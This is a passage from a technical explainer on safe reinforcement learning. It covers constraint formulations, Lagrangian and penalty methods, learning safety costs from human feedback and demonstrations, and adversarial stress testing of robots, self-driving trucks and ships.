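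Several of the seven constraints are closely related. Average time in unsafe states is an average total cost in which every unsafe step has a cost of 1. Requiring the total cost to stay within a budget with certainty is equivalent to limiting each step's cost to the remaining budget, which Sootla and colleagues add to the state. Wachi and colleagues use this equivalence to show that the last constraint in the table covers the two above it.

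They use the same trick for averages, with the average remaining budget as the limit at each step. This result has limited use because the average remaining budget depends on the policy, so the designer can't write down the limits before training.

A limit on the average at each step can also allow violations in almost every rollout. If a robot has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe at each of 500 steps, it meets a limit of 0.01 at every step, but more than 99% of its rollouts contain at least one unsafe step.

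A limit on average cost is not enough for some uses. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover, which a single violation may destroy. The paper's algorithm estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error, and takes only actions whose cost would be within the limit even at the top of that margin. If no such action exists, the agent makes an emergency stop, restarts from its initial state, and receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop.

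The guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, and only if the error margins are right. It also requires an emergency stop that works from anywhere, which is a strong assumption on Mars. The paper acknowledges that human help is expensive in hazardous places and leaves that case to future work. According to the 2024 survey, constraints that must hold with certainty usually make an agent safer but lower its task reward.

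### From a probability to a count

Many people would call a robot safe if it rarely has an accident. This definition limits the probability of any violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana et al., 2019) explains that an agent can estimate this probability from experience but has no straightforward way to adjust its policy to lower it. The paper instead limits the number of unsafe steps, which is easier to train on because it is a sum over steps.

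Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in a rollout. The any-violation measure, $\mathbb{1}[N \ge 1]$, never exceeds $N$, so averaging both over all rollouts gives

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

If the average count is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of rollouts contain a violation. The gap between the two sides follows from writing the average count as

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = P(N \ge 1)\;\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

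The count therefore overstates the probability by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in a failed rollout. If 5% of rollouts fail and each failure lasts 10 steps, the average count is 0.5. A designer who sets the count budget at 0.05 to allow a failure rate of up to 5% would reject this policy. With failures of 10 steps, the policy would pass only if it failed in at most 0.5% of rollouts.

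Paternain and colleagues put the limit in terms of the average share of unsafe steps, which must be at most $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. For a run of 500 steps and a $\delta$ of 5%, that is one unsafe step in 10,000. There may be no policy that meets this limit, even if many meet the original one.

The inequality also fails with discounting. If every rollout has exactly one unsafe step, at step 300, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the count to about 0.049. The policy then meets a budget of 0.05 even though every rollout is unsafe. For this reason, the survey's theorem about counts and probabilities sets the discount factor to 1.

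### The Lagrangian method

Once the constraint is a limit on average total cost, the usual way to train on it is the *Lagrangian method*. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, as a penalty does, but it adjusts the weight during training. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its average total cost. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the quantity to maximise is

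$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

*SGPC* (2026) describes the usual procedure for algorithms with critics, which repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy, then train one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future cost.
2. Change the policy to favour actions for which predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost is high.
3. Compare the cost with the budget and update the multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

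While the policy overspends, the multiplier rises and cost matters more. When the policy has budget to spare, the multiplier falls.

Now suppose an agent has a fast policy that earns 10 at cost 4 and a slow policy that earns 6 at cost 0, and the budget for average cost is 1. If the agent uses the fast policy with probability $p$, its average cost is $4p$ and its average reward is $6 + 4p$. The best it can do within the budget is $p = 1/4$, which gives an average reward of 7, but a quarter of its rollouts still cost 4.

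The next table shows what the Lagrangian method does here, starting from $\lambda = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. In each round, the agent adopts the policy with the higher penalised reward, which is $10 - 4\lambda$ for the fast policy and 6 for the slow one. Ties go to the slow policy.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
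| Policy | fast | fast | fast | fast | slow | slow | slow | fast |

From round 4 onwards the pattern repeats, with one fast round in every four. Over a full cycle, the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, both exactly right, but no single round has the right policy. If training stops after round 8, the final policy has a cost of 4 every time.

Paternain and colleagues prove that, if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare and the agent may choose at random, the best multiplier gives the same value as the constrained problem. In the example, that multiplier is $\lambda = 1$, where $L$ is 7 for every mixture of the two policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian method still need not converge to the best policy. In the example it doesn't, even though it finds the best multiplier, because nothing in $L$ favours the mixture that uses the fast policy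 a quarter of the time.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. They address it by making the multiplier $\lambda$ part of the state. The agent learns how to act for every value of $\lambda$ and keeps updating $\lambda$ after deployment. They prove that the long-run average then meets the constraint with probability 1, and that with a small enough step size the reward comes as close to the best possible as the designer wants. An agent with the two policies above would keep switching between them, so the constraint is guaranteed to hold on average over a long time, but not during any particular stretch.

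Neural network policies change gradually and usually include some randomness, so real training runs seldom jump between extremes this cleanly. The cost and multiplier still tend to swing, though. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control problem in which the goal is to keep the cost steady. Its controller estimates whatever is disturbing the cost and compensates for it, and the paper shows that the ordinary multiplier update is a special case of this method.

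### Fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with a step size of zero. For the delivery robot's two routes, no fixed penalty makes the quarter mixture the only best choice. Raising the penalty weight from 0.99 to 1.01 lowers the cost from 4 to 0 and never produces a policy with a cost of 1.

Ramirez and colleagues also measured how much tuning a fixed penalty takes, though in supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In one test, a neural network had to work with at least half of its connections removed. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven complete training runs, whereas earlier work with a constrained method had needed one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the penalty weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but the Lagrangian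 method did, with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. A bad step size can make training slower or less stable, but it doesn't change the target as a bad penalty weight does.

Penalties work better when the aim is to avoid something altogether, because the weight then only has to be large enough. How large depends mainly on how long the harm takes to arrive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state is stuck there and loses $C$ at every step from then on. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to such a state within $H$ steps, while a safe action lets the agent stay safe for ever. At best, the unsafe action earns the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the losses start. At worst, the safe action earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ for ever. Comparing the two discounted totals shows that the safe action is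 always better if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when the harm occurs within 10 steps. If the harm can take 300 steps to occur, the penalty has to be more than 19.

A designer can also penalise whole rollouts that exceed the budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty keeps every rollout within budget, and that a large enough finite penalty gives policies that meet the average constraint. These policies may earn less reward than the constraint allows. In the fast-and-slow example, any penalty above 4 on an over-budget rollout makes the agent always choose the slow policy, which earns 6 when 7 was possible.

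#### The case for using rewards alone

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) argues that safe reinforcement learning doesn't need a separate cost function. It repeats the common objection that costs can be as hard to write as rewards, and adds that constrained methods still break their constraints too often in practice. It proposes working out the right penalty and putting it in the reward instead.

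Their setting is a task that always ends, either in a safe state or in an unsafe one, with no discounting. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. If task rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected time to finish, over all starting states and all policies that do finish. $C$ measures how much control the agent has, as the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. (This $C$ is not the penalty above, and the formula works only if changes of policy that make no difference are excluded.) With rewards between −1 and 0, a longest expected run of 20 steps and $C = 0.5$, the result is −40. The penalty must grow as tasks get longer, because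 the agent might otherwise prefer a quick accident to a long safe route. It must also grow as the agent's control weakens, because a safer policy then reduces the risk only slightly.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a penalty beyond this value makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards are. A milder penalty is sometimes enough, although they state that any milder penalty makes optimal policies unsafe. For example, suppose the agent chooses once between a safe exit with reward 1 and an unsafe exit, and task rewards lie between −1 and 1. The formula gives −2, but a reward of −1.5 for the unsafe exit already makes the safe one better.

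Computing $D$ and $C$ would require knowing how every policy behaves, so in practice the agent uses its critic's value estimates. The penalty is the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, and it grows during training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a Safety Gym task they had modified so that any collision ended the episode. They compared it with two constrained methods, one of them Lagrangian, over ten training runs each, with a cost budget of zero. Both constrained methods earned high rewards but kept crashing. The agent with the learned penalty crashed far less often and earned somewhat less reward.

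With a budget of zero, every crash raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it, so a Lagrangian agent should eventually become very cautious. The agent hadn't done so, but this may be due more to how slowly the multiplier rose than to a weakness of constraints in general.

The main argument for using a constraint instead is that many requirements specify a level. A designer who accepts one collision in a thousand trips can write that as a constraint, whereas the penalty in *ROSARL* always produces the lowest possible collision rate, even if the agent does much worse at the task. The robot that must divide its time between two regions is even harder to handle with a penalty, because there is no single bad event to penalise. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only unsafe states that end the run, treats all of them as equally bad and produces very risk-averse agents.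 When a hazard ends the run and no rate of it is acceptable, their method is simpler than a constraint and probably just as good.

### Probability limits on a humanoid and a drone

In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues set out to limit the probability of any violation on real robots (*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*). The limit was 10% per run for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and 5% for a Crazyflie, a small drone.

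Their method has no multiplier. At each update it first computes the step that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, would take to improve the task reward. Let $V$ be the estimated average cost minus the budget, $\nabla V$ its gradient, and $\xi$ the proposed change to the policy's parameters. The step goes ahead unchanged if

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0,$$

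where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. If it fails this test, the method takes the nearest step that passes. When the policy is over budget, $V$ is positive, so only steps that reduce the cost can pass. When the policy is under budget, a step may raise the cost, but only by a fraction of what is left.

They first tried a constraint that scores each rollout 0 or 1 depending on whether it contains a violation, but learning tended to stall, which they suspect was because the signal was too sparse. They therefore counted unsafe steps instead, using a smoothed cost that decreases as the robot stays further from danger.

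The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulated runs of 10 seconds, or 500 steps. It had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 m while crawling. The drone had to fly to a target that moved every 5 seconds, staying 0.1 m from the edge of the arena and from obstacles, some of which flew at it. Each policy trained on 500 to 800 million simulated steps, and the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

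In all four tasks, the method had fewer runs with violations than plain PPO, with a similar task reward. In the squatting task, which also included other safe methods, the new method was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO and performed about as well. It also beat constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method, on both safety and performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as the new method when the penalty weight was right, but the right weight varied a lot between tasks. On the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

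The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided the obstacles. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no trial count. It plots violation rates during training but doesn't list final rates to compare with the 10% and 5% limits.

The theory behind those limits gives no guarantee at the settings used. With a discount factor of 1, the constraint on unsafe steps implies the probability limit exactly. Mestres and colleagues got better results with 0.99, and they give a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. For a 500-step humanoid run, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They say that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments don't meet some of the theory's assumptions.

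They also cite as advantages that the method has no penalty weight to tune and that its constants needed little tuning on the drone. But $\alpha$ was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid.

### What an average cost hides

A report on a trained agent often gives one safety number, the average cost. The three policies below all average 0.5 unsafe steps per 500-step rollout.

| Policy | Rollouts with a violation | Unsafe steps in each of them | Average per rollout |
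|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 |

If the designer limits the average total cost, all three policies are equally acceptable, and the limit doesn't distinguish frequent slips from rare disasters. Averages for each step don't help either. If the violations of A and B are spread evenly over the run, both policies have a 0.1% chance of being unsafe at any given step.

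With a 5% limit on the probability of any violation, A fails while B and C pass, a difference the average doesn't show. But the limit ignores how bad a failure is, so C does best under it even though its failures last the entire run. If every rollout had to stay within a budget of one unsafe step, only A would pass. The average is 0.5 for all three, which is below that budget, so a reader who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that all three comply.

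The training method can also make the average cost hard to interpret. Lagrangian training may cycle between policies, in which case an average over the last few rounds may not match the cost of any one of them. With a fixed penalty, there may be no stated limit to compare the average with.

If a constraint must hold with certainty, a single bad rollout from C is enough to show that C violates it. For any other constraint in the first table, the tester also needs to know how common such rollouts are. Even an accurate average applies only to the training conditions, and a policy that has learned to use its whole budget has no margin left for disturbances it didn't meet in training.

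## Learn the score when it cannot be written down

When a safety score is too hard to write down, a designer can learn it from people's judgements of rollouts or from recordings of safe driving. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use the example of an aggressive lane change. A passenger can usually recognise one, but nobody has a good formula for it. The gap to the car behind matters, as do that car's speed, the sharpness of the turn and how much warning other drivers get. Chirra et al. add that passengers disagree about what is safe, and that a cost function covering every nearby vehicle and pedestrian may take too much computation even if someone writes it.

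### Labels on segments

The simplest judgement is one label per rollout, safe or unsafe. But most constrained training algorithms need a cost at every step, which raises the *credit-assignment problem*: the label "unsafe" on a 300-step drive doesn't show which steps made it unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues make the problem smaller by cutting rollouts into segments. An evaluator watches the whole rollout, then labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The designer knows the cost budget and assumes that each step costs either 0 or 1. If $p(s,a)$ is a model's estimate of the probability that a step is safe, the estimated probability that a segment is safe is the product of $p(s_t,a_t)$ over its steps. Maximizing the likelihood of the evaluator's labels, the obvious way to train the model, becomes unstable on long segments because this product gets very small. Even if the model gives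 every step a 99% probability of being safe, the estimate for a 500-step segment is only 0.7%.

Their way round this is to give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on single steps, with the loss

$$-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{safe segments}} \log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unsafe segments}} \log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

These labels are always right for unsafe steps, but a harmless step is mislabeled whenever it shares a segment with an unsafe one. With enough data, $p(s,a)$ approaches the share of the step's appearances that were in safe segments, and the learned cost is 1 if that share is below half. For example, drivers who cut in often brake gently first, so gentle braking might appear in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones. It would then get a cost of 1, even though it is harmless.

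If the feedback covers every kind of step, the ideal learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within budget under the learned cost also does so under the true cost. Shorter segments reduce the overestimate, but only single-step segments are sure to remove it.

To save the evaluator's time, the method queries the evaluator only about rollouts that contain enough new states. It groups similar states with a hash function and counts a state as new if no labelled rollout has reached its group. The number of queries falls as the agent's behaviour settles. In one comparison, the method used about 1,950 queries and beat random and uncertainty-based selection, which had 2,000.

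On 7 of 11 simulated robot tasks, the agent earned about 80% or more of the reward of an agent that knew the true cost. The comparison was demanding because it set the agent's average over six training runs against the other agent's best run. A cost learned from a simpler robot also worked for a four-legged one, which earned a reward of 1.20 on a navigation task, compared with 1.45 under the true cost, and stayed within the budget.

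In three driving tasks, including a lane change, the agent was about as safe as one that knew the true cost. But these tasks used segments of a single step, because an untrained agent drove so badly that the evaluator would have labeled every long segment unsafe, and the model would have learned nothing from those labels. So in the case that motivates the method, an evaluator has to judge individual steps. In these experiments, the evaluator was a script.

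### Labels on whole rollouts

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, manage with one label per rollout, and their designer doesn't need to know the budget or even the number of safety requirements. Their method, TraCeS, uses a neural network that reads a rollout step by step and keeps a running summary of it. After each step, the network estimates the probability $P_t$ that the rollout so far is safe. The *safety credit* of a step is the factor by which this estimate changes:

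$$\Delta_t = \frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}, \qquad P_{-1}=1, \qquad \prod_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t = P_T.$$

If the estimates over four steps are 0.98, 0.97, 0.39 and 0.39, the credits are 0.98, 0.99, 0.40 and 1.00, so the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop. No credit can exceed 1, so a later step can't undo an earlier violation.

Training compares only the final estimate with the label $\psi$, which is 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, through the cross-entropy loss

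$$-\big[\psi\log P_T + (1-\psi)\log(1-P_T)\big].$$

The learned score is again a product of step values, but each value depends on the history. Training on earlier data makes the model about 95% accurate before the agent starts training.

The quantity $-\log\Delta_t$ is never negative and adds up over a rollout, so it can serve as a step cost in the Lagrangian method. Low and Kumar want at least 90% of rollouts to be safe, and they get there by requiring

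$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t -\log\Delta_t\Big] \le -\log 0.9 \approx 0.105.$$

If the model's probabilities are right, this condition is stricter than the 90% target. In the example above, the third step alone adds 0.91 to the sum, more than eight times the budget. In practice the sum is also discounted, which weakens the guarantee.

The network also estimates how uncertain each credit is. TraCeS selects rollouts for labelling when their total credit has a large standard deviation relative to its mean. Labelling every rollout instead gave similar results.

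Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 unsafe steps. The agent averaged between 11 and 25 unsafe steps on every task. On 11 tasks, it earned 79% to 99% of the reward of a Lagrangian agent that knew which steps were unsafe and what the limit was. On the remaining task, it earned more than the Lagrangian agent. The Lagrangian agent exceeded the limit on five tasks, so having this information didn't guarantee safety either. TraCeS requested roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labels per task, which again came from a script. A person who spent a minute on each label would need 44 to 147 hours per task.

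The learned costs were near zero during long safe stretches, as they should be. They were highest just after the hidden total passed 25, with smaller spikes at other unsafe steps. The peak follows from the labels, since a rollout was labelled unsafe only when it exceeded the budget. The model had mostly learned to identify the step that took the total over the budget, which may not be the worst manoeuvre in the rollout.

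Sometimes a method must learn from a fixed set of recordings, with no way to get more labels. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, use recordings that end at the first violation. Their network predicts at each step whether a violation is coming, and a rise in this prediction becomes the step's cost. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up exactly to the rollout's label. The method cut violations roughly fivefold in highway driving and a robot-arm task. Gelo and colleagues caution that the costs reflect correlation, not causation. For example, sounding the horn will get a cost if drivers tend to do it before a crash.

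### Comparisons between rollouts

People may also find it easier to say which of two rollouts is safer than to grade either one. But comparisons only rank the rollouts, and a constraint on average cost depends on how large each cost is. For example, four rollouts with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the same ranking as four with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 40, but the average cost is 1.5 for the first set and 10.75 for the second.

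Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that the standard model for comparisons underestimates rare, very high costs, even with safe-or-unsafe labels added. They propose pushing the learned cost of every unsafe rollout a set margin past the threshold. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, they compared four agents:

| How the agent got its cost | Reward | True cost |
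|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Standard comparison model | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| Comparison model with the margin | 23.4 | 18.5 |

The margin also kept the agent within its limit on a lane-change task, where the standard model exceeded it. However, doubling the margin made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues also assume that the people giving feedback make no mistakes.

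### Demonstrations of safe behaviour

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the constraints they follow. For example, if experienced drivers never take a tempting shortcut, there is probably a rule against it. A typical method repeats two steps until the learner behaves like the experts. It trains the learner to maximise the task reward under the current guess at the constraints, then tightens the constraints on states that the learner visits and the experts don't.

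The same demonstrations can have several explanations, because an expert may avoid a road either because it is forbidden or because it isn't worth taking. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. Learning the reward from the same demonstrations doesn't solve this problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous when a safety constraint affects the expert's choices.

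Even with a known reward, the learner and the expert may differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Fan and colleagues, who learn a constraint in order to attack trained agents, train a network to output −1 on expert states and +1 on learner states. If the expert keeps to the right-hand lane out of habit and the learner doesn't, the left-hand lane gets a high cost. They acknowledge that distinguishing expert states from learner states is a different goal from identifying violations. Their constraint did seem to capture more than unfamiliarity, since it guided attacks better than distance from the demonstrations in 9 of 12 conditions. But on a task where fewer than one step in a thousand was a violation, learning worked with some demonstrations and failed with others.

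Some methods deliberately treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) scores a state by the estimated probability that it belongs among the demonstrated states. This caution is sensible for an agent, but an adversary using such a score would report many rollouts that are unusual but safe.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use the reward to distinguish rollouts that break an unknown constraint from those that are merely unusual. They alter the expert's actions slightly, predict the result with a learned model of the environment, and keep only the altered rollouts predicted to earn more reward than the original. If the expert's behaviour is optimal, such a rollout must break the constraint, because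 otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.707 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also used rollouts from possibly unsafe policies. On five robot tasks, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one. The argument fails if the expert is more careful than the rules require, because a habit that lowers reward is indistinguishable from a constraint. The demonstrations also contain no evidence of a hazard if no rewarding route goes near it.

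### Searching for the score's mistakes

People can label a hazard only if some rollout shows it. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, created such rollouts artificially. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST. It learns a model of the environment from random behaviour, then searches for imaginary rollouts that maximise

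$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the rollout's probability under that model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the rollout must be. ReQueST runs the search with four versions of $J$:

- High predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good.
- Low predicted reward, which shows what the model treats as unsafe.
- Disagreement among several copies of the model, which marks rollouts whose labels are likely to change it.
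- Distance from the rollouts already labelled, which widens the coverage.

A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model trains on the new labels, and the search starts again.

In the main safety test, an agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, beside a trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on rollouts from the training environment detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the task so that ordinary rollouts would miss the trap, and they used a program to simulate the user.

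*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) named 3D environments as a next step. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) moved to 3D environments and replaced simulated users with paid contractors. The agent had to collect apples without falling off an edge or, in another version, without touching certain blocks. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring so that a network could learn to simulate the environment. They then spent 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing curves of how good each moment was. In the second round of labelling, half the rollouts came from a search for high predicted reward and half from a search for low predicted reward.

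Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls from the edge than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors accounted for most of the remaining falls. The agent ate two of the three apples on average.

More recent work applies the idea to reward models for language models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that searches for text the reward model scores wrongly. Training the reward model on these examples makes it harder to exploit. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also uses reward-guided search to find a reward model's failures.

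### Why an adversary is a harsh test

A learned score can be accurate on ordinary rollouts and still mislead an adversary. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 is unsafe, and the model correctly classifies that one and 99.9% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 rollouts, it will flag about ten safe ones and one real failure. The share of false alarms may be even higher when an adversary minimises the learned score, because it moves towards the rollouts the model rates lowest, including kinds that were not labelled in the model's training data. Someone therefore has to check whether each reported failure is real.

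An agent in training gains from dangerous behaviour that the model rates as safe, while the adversary gains from safe behaviour that the model rates as dangerous. Chirra and colleagues' method errs towards caution, which is reassuring in training but gives the adversary more false alarms to exploit in testing.

People can label the adversary's lowest-scoring rollouts and retrain the model on them, much as ReQueST does with low predicted reward. This removes false alarms, but it won't reveal real failures that the model scores as safe, because the adversary only searches for low scores. Finding those failures requires searching for high-scoring rollouts too and having people label them.

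## Set the adversary's limits and objective

Before the search starts, the tester has to decide what the adversary may change, by how much, and which failures are worth finding. An adversary with too much freedom will mostly produce crashes that no controller could have prevented, and engineers learn little from those.

### What the adversary may control

| The adversary sets | For example | What a failure can reveal |
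|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the positions, lanes and speeds of two cars | situations the agent rarely met in training |
| Sensor readings | an error in the perceived position of another vehicle | decisions that rely too heavily on accurate perception |
| Forces | a push on a cart that is balancing a pole | a controller with too little in reserve |
| Other agents | the path of a pedestrian or a ship | late reactions and bad predictions |
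| Random seeds | the simulator's random-number generator | any failure that the simulator's own random events can cause |

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a test in which a car approaches a crossing at 11.2 m/s from 35 m away as a pedestrian starts to cross. The adversary controls both the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It can therefore find failures that need both, such as a pedestrian speeding up just as the sensors report the wrong position. The engineer then has to replay the run with one disturbance removed to see which one mattered.

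A starting state needs separate scrutiny because the tested agent's actions did not lead to it. In one near collision that Lee and colleagues found, two aircraft started out heading away from each other while turning towards each other. It was unclear whether aircraft would ever get into those positions in real flight.

Random seeds help when the tester can't see inside the simulator. A seed is a number that determines a random-number generator's output. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance system ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal memory, so their adversary chose a new seed at each step. The simulator used the seed to draw a disturbance from its own probability model, then returned how likely that disturbance was, whether a failure had occurred and how close the aircraft had come to each other. Replaying the seeds reproduces the run exactly.

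Stanford AI Lab points out that this arrangement suits organisations that don't want to expose how their system works. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary can't improve a promising disturbance by adjusting its seed slightly.

### Bounds, probabilities and rules of behaviour

The simplest limit is a hard bound on size, such as a sensor error of at most 0.1 m. A tester can set one without data on how often errors occur. But it treats all errors within it as equally acceptable, including an error of exactly 0.1 m in the worst direction at all 500 steps of a run.

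A probability model makes such a run count as very unlikely. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used one to test the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the adversary added errors to the position at which the truck perceived it. The errors followed a normal distribution that widened with distance. Along the road, the standard deviation in metres was

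$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1,$$

where $x$ is the distance to the other vehicle along the road. At 50 m, the standard deviation is therefore 2 m.

Warner and colleagues treated the sensor model as a minimum requirement instead of measuring a real sensor, and argued that any sensor that meets it should be at least as safe. This argument considers only the size of the errors. A real sensor can err in the same direction for several seconds, and a model that draws each error independently will produce that pattern far less often than the real sensor does.

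When the adversary controls other road users or ships, the tester can also impose rules of plausible behaviour. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance system against two other ships. Earlier adversaries had set a ship's acceleration at short, regular intervals, which could produce a ship that kept steering straight at the tested one. Their adversary could choose only waypoints, at most five for each ship. Each change of course could be at most 30 degrees, and each waypoint had to bring the ship closer to its destination. The adversary also lost reward for abrupt changes between one turn and the next.

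Even with these rules, 68 of the 100 traffic cases ended in a collision with the tested ship. But the adversary had trained on those same cases, and the tested system was simple and could respond to only one ship at a time, so the rate is weak evidence about commercial systems.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Even with limits on the disturbances, some failures may not be the tested agent's fault. Warner and colleagues found nine collisions in one set of 300 runs and calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid each one. If the truck is closing on another vehicle at speed $v$ with a gap $g$, and the other vehicle holds its speed, the truck needs a deceleration of $v^2/2g$. At 10 m/s and a gap of 10 m, that is 5 m/s². At a gap of 5 m, it is 10 m/s², more than the truck's maximum of about 7 m/s². By this test, four of the collisions were unavoidable and the planner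 was to blame for the other five.

The test may be too lenient, because a planner that always brakes too late will eventually need more braking than the truck can provide. On average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so braking harder a moment earlier might have prevented some of the "unavoidable" collisions.

A fairer test looks at what the other vehicle did when it began its manoeuvre. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, built such a test into the adversary's objective. Their method, DYNASTO, pits one adversarial car against a tested car on a simulated two-lane highway. It uses a safe following distance, which with their settings is

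$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5,$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_l$ the speed of the car in front. The first term is the difference between their braking distances at 5 m/s². The second is how far the rear car travels during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the last is a margin of 5 m. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m. If the front car slows to 20 m/s, it rises to 32.5 m.

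DYNASTO discards a collision as invalid if the adversary did any of the following before it:

- cut in with less than the safe distance
- braked in front of the tested car with less than the safe distance between them
- accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane

Humeniuk and colleagues wrote these rules in signal temporal logic, so a program can apply them to every recorded run. They checked the rules against 50 scenarios that people had labelled. The adversary gets 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one, in proportion to how far inside the safe distance it was when it began the unsafe manoeuvre. It also gets a small reward at each step for being closer than the safe distance, which guides it before it has found any collisions.

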